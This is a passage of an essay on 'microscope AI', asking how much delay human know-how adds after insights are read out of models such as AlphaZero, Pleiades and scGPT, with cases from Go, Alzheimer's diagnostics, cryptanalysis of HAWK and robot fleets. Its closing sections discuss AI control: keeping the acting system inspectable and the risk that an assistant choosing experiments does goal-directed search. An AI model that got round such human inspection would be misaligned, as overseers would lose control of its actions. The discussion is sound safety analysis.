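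The study shows that the gap between a concept in a network and a person's ability to use it can be fairly small. The players made some progress after looking at about a dozen solved positions, without a teacher who understood the concepts. But they had spent their lives learning chess, and the concepts had been selected to be teachable. Other concepts may be much harder to learn. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a different chess model that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers.

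AlphaZero is also an unusual model because it can do what its insights are about. It plays chess, so the grandmasters could study its play as an apprentice studies a master's work. A model that only predicts, as in the strict version of microscope AI, gives people no such demonstration. Schut and colleagues suggest that people might learn more if they could try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replied. Go players have been doing almost exactly that since 2017.

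### When Go players improved

In March 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier program from DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with moves that professionals found baffling. DeepMind later published 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, but did not release the program. In October 2017 programmers released Leela Zero, a comparable program that anyone could run. Study tools built around it let players enter a position from one of their own games, see which moves the program was evaluating, and try a different move to see how much it reduced their estimated chance of winning.

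Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, used this sequence of events to ask what people had learned from. They took 1.3 million moves that 357 Korean professionals made between 2014 and 2020, and measured for each one

gap = (chance of winning after Leela Zero's move) − (chance of winning after the player's move)

Leela Zero estimated both chances. A gap of zero means the player's move was as good as the program's. The average gap was about 3.5 percentage points, and it hardly changed in the 19 months after AlphaGo's victory. After the open programs appeared, it fell clearly over the first 50 moves of the game, but not in the middle of the game, where positions are most complicated.

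Shin and colleagues concluded that players had learned from the program's reasoning, not from its actions alone. But "reasoning" overstates what the tools display. They show the program's top-ranked moves, the likely continuations, and a rating of each position, but they don't explain these judgments or reveal anything about the network's internals. It seems more accurate to say that players could now look up what to play in any position, as often as they liked, and have their mistakes corrected immediately. On this reading, the result is evidence for the value of practice with feedback rather than of explanation.

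The timing doesn't settle the matter either, because players may have needed more than 19 months to absorb AlphaGo's games, whatever became available later. Shin and colleagues therefore looked at players doing compulsory military service when the programs appeared, who had little access to them. These players did not improve. This wasn't simply because soldiers play worse, since service before AlphaGo had no visible effect on the quality of play. Compared with the soldiers, players with access gained about 0.28 percentage points after the open programs came out, and about 0.08 before that. But the earlier figure is so uncertain (a 95 per cent interval from roughly −0.19 to 0.34) that the true gain in that period could have been as large as the later one. Soldiers also missed the conversations in which other professionals worked out what the new moves meant.

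Players did more than memorise the programs' moves. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of moves was nearly flat for 66 years, then rose. It rose even among the roughly 60 per cent of moves that differed from the program's choice, and among replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's line. It also rose after the twentieth move, by which point 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Players can't have memorised answers to positions that had never occurred, so they must have acquired some ability to judge new ones.

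They also left the old opening sequences earlier than before. But Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) found in *The dual edges of AI* that professional play became less diverse as knowledge advanced. Both findings can be true, because players can abandon tradition and still all adopt the same new ideas.

Chess players learned quickly compared with the laboratories and factories. *Computers and chess masters*, an article on AI and elite performance, summarises research in which the quality of moves rose by more than half a percentage point within a year of a free program's release. The gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones, perhaps because the more experienced players had more habits to unlearn.

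The third premise therefore looks false for Go. Nobody had the new know-how in 2016, but the program had the ability, and from 2017 every professional could consult it daily. It served as a source laboratory that was always available and always showed what it would play, and players could try its moves freely. To learn from a model in the same way, a chemist would need one that could reliably judge each attempt, and in chemistry that judgment usually has to come from an experiment.

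### A blood marker for Alzheimer's disease

A medical case from 2026 is closer to what proponents of microscope AI had in mind. Prima Mente, an AI biology company, trained a model called Pleiades on human DNA, including the loose fragments that dying cells release into the blood. With a classifier added on top, Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample. Goodfire, an interpretability company, then examined how it did so and reported the results in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*.

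Its researchers expected the answer to be methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that earlier research had linked to the disease. They first checked which properties of a fragment they could recover from the model's activations, and found both methylation and length. A property can be present in a model without affecting its predictions, so they then separated the activations into features and estimated how much each contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length.

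They then built a much simpler classifier that uses fragment lengths directly, without Pleiades. They started with 2,478 candidate measurements, each a statistic about fragment length in one region of the genome, and kept the 11 that were useful in at least 90% of repeated samples of the data. Many of these measured the share of fragments shorter than the stretch of DNA wrapped around a single protein spool in the cell nucleus.

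The data for building the classifier came from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire tested it on 25 people from a separate group. The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient than to a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Measurements used | AUROC in the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
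|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

With so few people, the intervals are wide and overlap a good deal. Fragment length probably carries some information about the disease in this group, but the test can't show that it is a better marker than methylation. The combined classifier did no better than guessing on people with Parkinson's disease (0.51), which suggests that it doesn't merely detect any brain disease. Goodfire says that length might be tracking some other difference between patients and healthy people, and that it has not shown a biological mechanism. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that interpretability leads to discoveries.

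Before doctors could use the marker, researchers would have to confirm it in much larger and more varied groups, choose a cutoff score for a positive result, compare it with existing blood tests, and satisfy regulators. Little of this work is a matter of know-how, since recruiting and following patients takes time however skilled the researchers are. Goodfire says that validation in larger groups is under way.

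Measuring fragment lengths the same way everywhere does depend on know-how. Blood that stands too long before processing, for example, picks up long pieces of DNA from its own white cells. Goodfire's researchers were concerned enough about differences between batches that they ranked the measurements within each person instead of using the raw values. The third premise is literally true here, because no one had been using the marker for Alzheimer's disease. But this makes little difference, because cancer researchers already have most of the skills. They study the lengths of DNA fragments in blood, and laboratories already know how to extract and sequence them.

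GEN's *Prima Mente Unlocks Early-Stage Alzheimer's Diagnostics with Epigenome Model* reports that the full model, Pleiades, is already in a clinical study at 15 sites in Britain. It also gives a success rate of 89 per cent for detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, which applies to Pleiades and not to Goodfire's simple classifier. A hospital that trusted Pleiades could use it without anyone knowing that fragment length mattered.

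### An algorithm taken out of scGPT

Sometimes researchers can extract a working procedure rather than a fact. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (Kendiukhov, March 2026) describes one taken from scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in individual cells. Inside the model, blood cells lie on a compact map where related types are close together and the branches follow the development of stem cells into mature ones.

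The extraction has three stages. Kendiukhov first copied weights from the model and used them, unchanged, as a formula for transforming a cell's gene activity. A small adaptor then reduced the output to ten numbers. Kendiukhov trained the adaptor using a chart of known blood-cell development, so that cells a few developmental steps apart would get similar numbers. Finally, a tiny readout turned the ten numbers into an answer for a particular task, such as telling two kinds of immune cell apart. The copied part can shrink to 0.73 megabytes, less than many photographs.

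On data from other donors, the algorithm put cells in developmental order better than the established methods. Its rank correlation with the known order was 0.439, against 0.331 for the next best. These figures ignore direction, because the method may order cells backwards, from mature to immature. It was also the best at distinguishing some closely related cell types, but other methods did better on several broader classification measures. It did not transfer reliably to a small set of lung data.

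A laboratory that already measures gene activity in single cells could run this algorithm without understanding why it works, because the knowledge is built into it, as with the bracket on the assembly line. Users would still have to prepare their data in the right form, supply labelled examples for a new task, and recognise the cells for which the algorithm gives bad answers. The lung result suggests that this last skill, which the algorithm can't supply, matters.

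The extracted algorithm may give people little new insight. Because the adaptor learned from a chart that biologists had drawn, the algorithm mostly packages what they already knew about how blood develops. An analysis did connect its components with recognisable groups of genes, which makes it more intelligible than the model it came from. But users get the benefit whether or not they read that analysis, so there is very little barrier between extracting the algorithm and using it.

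### Explaining the model or the world

All of this assumes that what researchers find in a model is also true of the world. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (July 2026) object in *From Observation to Insight* that interpretability explains only the model. A model may predict well by using regularities that have little to do with the underlying causes, and then even a perfect account of the model would describe nature poorly.

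Single-cell models, including scGPT, use attention patterns to determine how they combine information about different genes. An examination of these patterns found that they reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control which. The models also did no better than simple methods at predicting what happens when an experimenter disturbs a gene. In another experiment, models learned to predict the orbits of planets accurately, but researchers who probed them did not find Newton's mechanics. Someone who used a rule read out of such a model might predict next year's orbits correctly but fail badly at planning a spacecraft's route.

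Posner and colleagues also acknowledge successes, such as features in protein models that correspond to known binding sites. They conclude that models must learn reusable mechanisms during training, because nobody can later extract mechanisms that a model never learned. They are promoting their own design for such models, but their examples don't depend on whether that design works.

How much the objection matters depends on what people want to do. In chess, a concept only has to help a player win. A diagnostic marker doesn't have to cause the disease, as long as the association holds in new patients. Someone hoping to treat Alzheimer's disease by changing the lengths of DNA fragments would need a causal connection, and Goodfire has no evidence of one.

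People trying to act on an insight can mistake an undetected error of this kind for a lack of know-how. When they follow the instructions and fail, they may conclude that they need more practice, which won't help if the model learned a coincidence.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) proposes treating any mechanism found in a model as a hypothesis about the world. Researchers would derive precise predictions from it and test them with new data, experiments or direct measurements, independently of the interpretability analysis and, where possible, of the model. Goodfire's test on a separate group of patients partly does this, because the simple classifier measures fragment length directly. The test is small, however, and examines only the association.

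Independent tests can't fully replace a source laboratory, but they can offer the same reassurance that an insight is sound, which gives a group good reason to persist through early failures. The tests take time, however, and for a new laboratory procedure they may require much of the skill that people are trying to acquire.

### What each form of insight leaves to learn

What people still have to learn depends largely on the form in which the insight reaches them.

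| Form | Example | What people still have to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | "Provoke the pawn before you retreat the bishop" | When the rule applies and when to break it |
| Worked examples | AlphaZero's solved puzzles | What the examples have in common, and how to apply it to new cases |
| Algorithm | The procedure extracted from scGPT | How to prepare the input, and when to distrust the output |
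| Measurable marker | The length of DNA fragments in blood | How to measure it consistently, and what to do about the result |
| Design to be built | A new alloy or laser | How to make the parts, put them together and find out why they fail |

A rule is the quickest to pass on, but even a short one may be hard to apply. "Cut the electrodes with a file" would have been enough for the laser builders, because they already knew how to use a file and when they needed electrodes. The advice about the bishop is just as short but much less useful, because it is hard to recognise the positions that call for it. Worked examples help with recognition, at least for experts, but a beginner would probably learn nothing from AlphaZero's puzzles.

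An algorithm takes the least learning to use, and a marker takes little if laboratories already measure something similar. Researchers can sometimes choose which form an insight takes. Goodfire's finding began as a description of what the model relied on and became a classifier with 11 inputs, which another laboratory could test without any skill in interpretability. Researchers who want an insight to reach practice quickly therefore have a reason to turn it into something that existing equipment can measure or run.

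That option is not available when the insight is a design for something nobody has made. Even with a proven design, the nuclear weapons programmes needed years to build the weapon. None of the insights from AlphaZero, Pleiades or scGPT required anyone to build anything new, so these cases can't show how long it would take to build a design read out of a model. If the design uses familiar materials and methods, existing engineers may already have most of the know-how. If it requires a process as delicate as making Fogbank, its first builders will have to discover which details matter, with no earlier success to compare their failures against.

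## How much delay know-how adds after understanding

The last premise of the argument about delay is that acquiring know-how takes time that faster understanding does not remove. A little arithmetic shows what would follow if this is true. Let U be the time people take to understand an insight, K the time they take to acquire the know-how for using it, and f the share of K that they can complete before they fully understand the insight. For example, a group might train its staff in the general techniques while other people are still working out what the model has learned. The time from the start to working use is then

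T = U + K − min(fK, U)

The last term is the time during which the two kinds of learning overlap. It can't exceed fK, because the rest of the know-how depends on the finished insight, and it can't exceed U, because the insight is finished by then.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that understanding takes 24 months, the know-how takes 18, and people can learn a third of the know-how in advance. The overlap is six months, so the whole process takes 36. If a better interpretability tool makes understanding ten times faster, the total falls to 18 months, which makes the whole process only twice as fast.

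| Months to understand (U) | Months to learn the know-how (K) | Total months | Months between understanding and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 18 | 36 | 12 |
| 6 | 18 | 18 | 12 |
| 2.4 | 18 | 18 | 15.6 |
| 24 | 9 | 30 | 6 |
| 2.4 | 9 | 9 | 6.6 |

Most of the tenfold improvement does not shorten the total delay. Making understanding four times faster brings the total down to 18 months, and going faster than that doesn't help, because the know-how takes 18 months to learn (K) even if people begin on the first day. The wait after understanding grows from 12 months to 15.6, because people have had less time to prepare. Anyone who measured the delay only from the moment of understanding would think the problem had got worse, although the device would be working a year and a half earlier.

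Once understanding is fast, the main way to save time is to shorten K, the delay that know-how adds. If K is one year, halving it saves a sixth of the total time when understanding takes two years, and about two-fifths when understanding takes ten weeks.

### What shortens the learning

If people learn through repeated attempts, K is roughly

K = n × (e + h)

where n is the number of rounds of attempts that have to follow one another, e is how long the experiment takes in each round, and h is how long people need to prepare it and interpret the result.

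Running attempts in parallel reduces n, the number of successive rounds. Forty two-week attempts take 80 weeks one at a time, but ten weeks in five batches of eight. This works when people can choose every attempt in a batch before seeing results from any of them. It works badly when one fault hides another, because people have to find the first before they can fix the second.

Existing skills also reduce n, because people have already made many of the necessary mistakes on something similar. This is why the blood marker for Alzheimer's disease needed so little new know-how. Simulation reduces e, as it did for the Go players who could test a move in seconds. But a simulation contains only what its makers knew to include, so the two breast-cancer laboratories could not have learned from one that stirring mattered. Better instruments can reduce both n and e by showing which step of a procedure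 failed, so people don't have to repeat the whole procedure to find out.

A group can also raise f by preparing early. TSMC trained engineers in Taiwan while contractors were building the Arizona factory, but it knew what those engineers would have to do. When an insight is still inside a model, people have to guess what to prepare for. The researchers' own expectations would have led a laboratory preparing for the Alzheimer's marker to perfect a methylation test. It would have learned to handle the right samples but to make the wrong measurement.

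### Where the arithmetic misleads

Understanding and know-how often aren't separate, though the formula treats them that way. The laser developer with four conflicting theories, for example, had a working device well before he understood it. If people understand an insight partly by trying to use it, a better interpretability tool speeds up only part of U.

Checking an insight can also take skill. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that its model Claude Mythos Preview found on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The model took a week to find the attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They had the written argument throughout, but they weren't experts in cryptography and spent several hundred hours learning enough to check the work and write the paper.

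The formula also assumes that K stays the same however well people understand the insight, which is the weakest part of the premise. Being told "a file will do" would have saved one laser laboratory months of work on its electrodes, and a good explanation might include that kind of detail. A tool that only delivers the same explanation sooner does not change K, but one that delivers a better explanation, including which details matter and why, could shorten both K and the time people take to understand the insight.

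Finally, the insight may be wrong, and people may discover this only when they try to use it. Suppose that half of all insights are wrong and that each wrong one takes up six months at the bench. On average there is one false start for every success. Ignoring any overlap during the false starts, the total rises from 36 months to 66 with slow understanding, and from 18 to about 26 with fast understanding. Fast understanding now shortens the total by a factor of two and a half, because people also get through the false insights sooner. But a faster method might be less reliable. If it were wrong four times out of five, the total would be about 52 months, not much better than the slow method's 66.

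When an experiment takes seconds on a computer, people can discover this kind of mistake very quickly. In June 2026 four researchers published a possible way to break HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Their method rested on four unproved assumptions, which they said they had not yet tested. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) describes trying to make the attack work with help from AI models. Within two days he had programmed much of it and was testing the assumptions. At a very small size, 17 of 2,467 trials succeeded, and at twice that size none of 51 did. So few trials prove little by themselves, but related measurements suggested that the number of attempts needed was growing far too fast. He traced the fault to the fourth assumption and published his analysis ten days after the original paper. One of the four researchers later accepted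 that the assumption was invalid.

### How much of past delays was due to know-how

The historical cases give some idea of how large K can be if we subtract the part of each delay that had other causes.

| Case | Delay | How far know-how explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Curved electrodes for the TEA laser | About six months, by Collins's estimate | Mostly, but one sentence from another laboratory would have been enough |
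| Russian sapphire measurement | About 20 years from the first reports, about one year from the first visit | Some of the 20 years, and much of the last one |
| Two laboratories sorting breast cells | More than a year | Almost entirely |
| Soviet atomic bomb, built with American documents | Four years | Partly, since the country also had to produce the nuclear material |
| Fogbank | Warhead one year late, about two years to relearn the process | Little of the lateness, and an unknown part of the two years |
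| Intel's chip process before Copy Exactly | About a year for yields to catch up | Mostly, through differences that nobody had recognised |
| TSMC's first Arizona factory | Some months | Little, compared with permits, labour disputes and a shortage of installers |

The longest delays are the least informative. In the sapphire case, few people were seriously trying for most of the twenty years. The delays most clearly caused by know-how last from about six months to perhaps two years. The 18 months in the invented example is thus plausible for a difficult technique, but not typical.

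These cases probably exaggerate the usual delay, because researchers write about transfers that went badly, not ones in which a laboratory got a method working within days of reading the paper. But every group in the table was trying to repeat something that had already been done, so none of these delays measures how long it takes to do something for the first time.

### An attack that needed no laboratory

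On 28 July 2026, a few weeks after the failed attempt on HAWK, Anthropic published an attack that worked. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to Saarinen's timeline. NIST, the American standards agency, now records the withdrawal in *Round 3 Additional Signatures*, its list of the schemes it is considering.

The interval was actually longer than a day, because Anthropic had sent the attack to the designers in June, giving them four to eight weeks to study it before anyone else saw it. That is still much shorter than any delay in the table, and know-how helps explain why.

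The designers of HAWK, a cryptographic scheme, already had nearly all the know-how they needed. HAWK's security depends on hiding the structure of a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. In *HAWK*, van Gent and Pulles (2025) had shown that anyone who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice could roughly halve the scheme's bits of security. Claude Mythos Preview found such a symmetry. Pulles was one of HAWK's designers, so the team knew at once what the discovery meant. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports van Gent's view that only one modest step had been missing, and adds that a person reached similar results later the same week.

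The attack was also easy to check because people could run it. For the smallest version of HAWK, it cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic's researchers became confident in this result much more easily than in the attack on AES, which needed far too much computation to run.

The designers could abandon HAWK overnight. This took no equipment, and no engineer had to replace any software because nobody was using the scheme. Repairing it is harder. Doubling the size of its keys would restore the lost security but remove most of its appeal. A better scheme will need more research, and Léo Ducas, one of the designers, told Leiden University that the team now has time to understand the ideas properly.

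Teams of AI agents searched the literature, ran experiments and wrote up this attack as mathematics and computer code that specialists could use. The case therefore shows how quickly experts can act on a clearly stated insight in a field without laboratories. Nobody had to read the attack out of a model's activations, so the case doesn't show how long people would take to state the same idea if they had to extract it from a concept vector.

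### Machines have to learn too

A delay of 18 months sounds like a serious handicap for microscope AI, whose ability to compete with agents was Hubinger's biggest doubt about it. But an agent that acts on the same insight needs know-how as well. A robot that has never cast a new alloy must also find out how to cast it. What know-how costs microscope AI is only the difference

K(people) − K(machines)

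If people need 18 months and machines need 15, people are three months slower, but the gap grows to 15 months if machines need only three. Extracting the insight is a separate delay, which an agent may avoid because it can use what it has learned without anyone translating it into human concepts.

The main reason to expect a large difference is that machines can copy one another. The essay *What fully automated firms will look like* predicts that in a company of AI workers, the tacit knowledge of millions of copies would be "perfectly preserved, shared, and given due consideration".

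 That is a forecast, but robots already do something like it on a small scale.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 robots that shared a single policy, the trained network that turns what a robot sees into movements. One of their tasks was to put a phone and its accessories into a box and close it. Whenever a robot failed, the system searched the fleet's successful attempts for similar situations and trained the shared policy more heavily on what the successful robots had done there. In a run lasting one working day, the robots made 9,834 attempts. The success rate rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent, measured on two robots that had not contributed to the training. The fleet accumulated about 660 robot-hours, which would take a single robot nearly four weeks of continuous work.

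Nobody has put such a policy into words, so it is tacit by the usual definition. But all of it can be transferred to another robot by copying a file. Copying should therefore help most after the first success, when people who had learned the technique would still have to train every new laboratory.

But the phone-packing task was unusually favourable. An attempt took about three minutes, and success was obvious. People had already trained the policy with demonstrations and corrections, and during the run they still reset the scene and recorded whether each attempt had succeeded. Pooling also requires enough experience, since a fleet of eight robots got worse at the task. All the robots were the same model. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a review of how robots share what they learn, notes that sharing a policy has required robots of the same kind, although different kinds can sometimes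 share experience.

Robots can also work continuously. If a laboratory's staff work 40 hours a week, its benches are idle for the other 128, so a robot could use them for about four times as long. The gain is smaller when the experiment already runs overnight unattended.

Slow experiments delay both people and machines, which reduces the mach
's relative advantage. Suppose, again with invented figures, that learning a technique takes 20 rounds, and that people need a week per round to prepare and interpret, while a machine needs almost no time. If each experiment takes two weeks, people need 60 weeks and the machine needs 40, so the machine is one and a half times as fast. If each takes an hour, people need a little over 20 weeks and the machine needs 20 hours, so it is about 170 times as fast, though the gap is still 20 weeks. At that speed, the machine could learn to use more than a hundred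 insights while people learned to use one. With two-week experiments, people might even close the 20-week gap by preparing the next round while the current experiment runs.

Microscope AI should therefore compete best where cells have to grow, metal has to age or patients have to be followed for years, and worst where machines can practise quickly and check their own results, as in software. K(machines) can also be the larger of the two, at least for now, as with the laboratory robot that got only a tenth as many bacterial colonies as people did.

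How much delay a group of AI developers can tolerate depends on its lead over competitors. According to evhub, a leading group that was well ahead of the next and had very good interpretability tools might be able to rely on microscopes for quite some time. A one-year lead would cover a three-month delay. But if each insight had to be working before people could look for the next, four such delays would use up the whole lead.

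### An AI assistant at the bench

People could reduce their handicap by using an AI assistant while they learn, but that would give up part of what makes microscope AI distinctive. In evhub's account, a microscope is useful because people can look inside it, whereas a tool or an "oracle" is useful for its output. An assistant that answers questions at the bench is a tool in this sense, and people would be relying on its advice to apply an insight they had extracted themselves.

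Hubinger's original proposal allowed the insights to guide action "either with a human in the loop or in some automated way". So a robot that follows a fixed program written by people who understand the insight seems compatible with the proposal, as do the safe systems that Hubinger thought people might build. In both cases, the predictive model does not act, and people can inspect the system that does.

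The risk an assistant adds depends on what it does. One that retrieves a standard protocol adds little, because people can compare the protocol with other sources. One that watches through a camera and tells people what to change has more influence over what happens. If it also chooses each experiment based on the results of the last, as GPT-5 did when it improved the method for joining DNA, it is searching for the best way to reach an objective. The first step of Hubinger's proposal tries to rule out this kind of search in the predictive model.

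A group could limit the risk by using a separate, weaker model as the assistant and leaving the decisions to people. But a weak assistant would help mainly with skills that people already learn in weeks. Learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes the longest, and an assistant good enough to shorten that would give advice that the people at the bench could not easily check.
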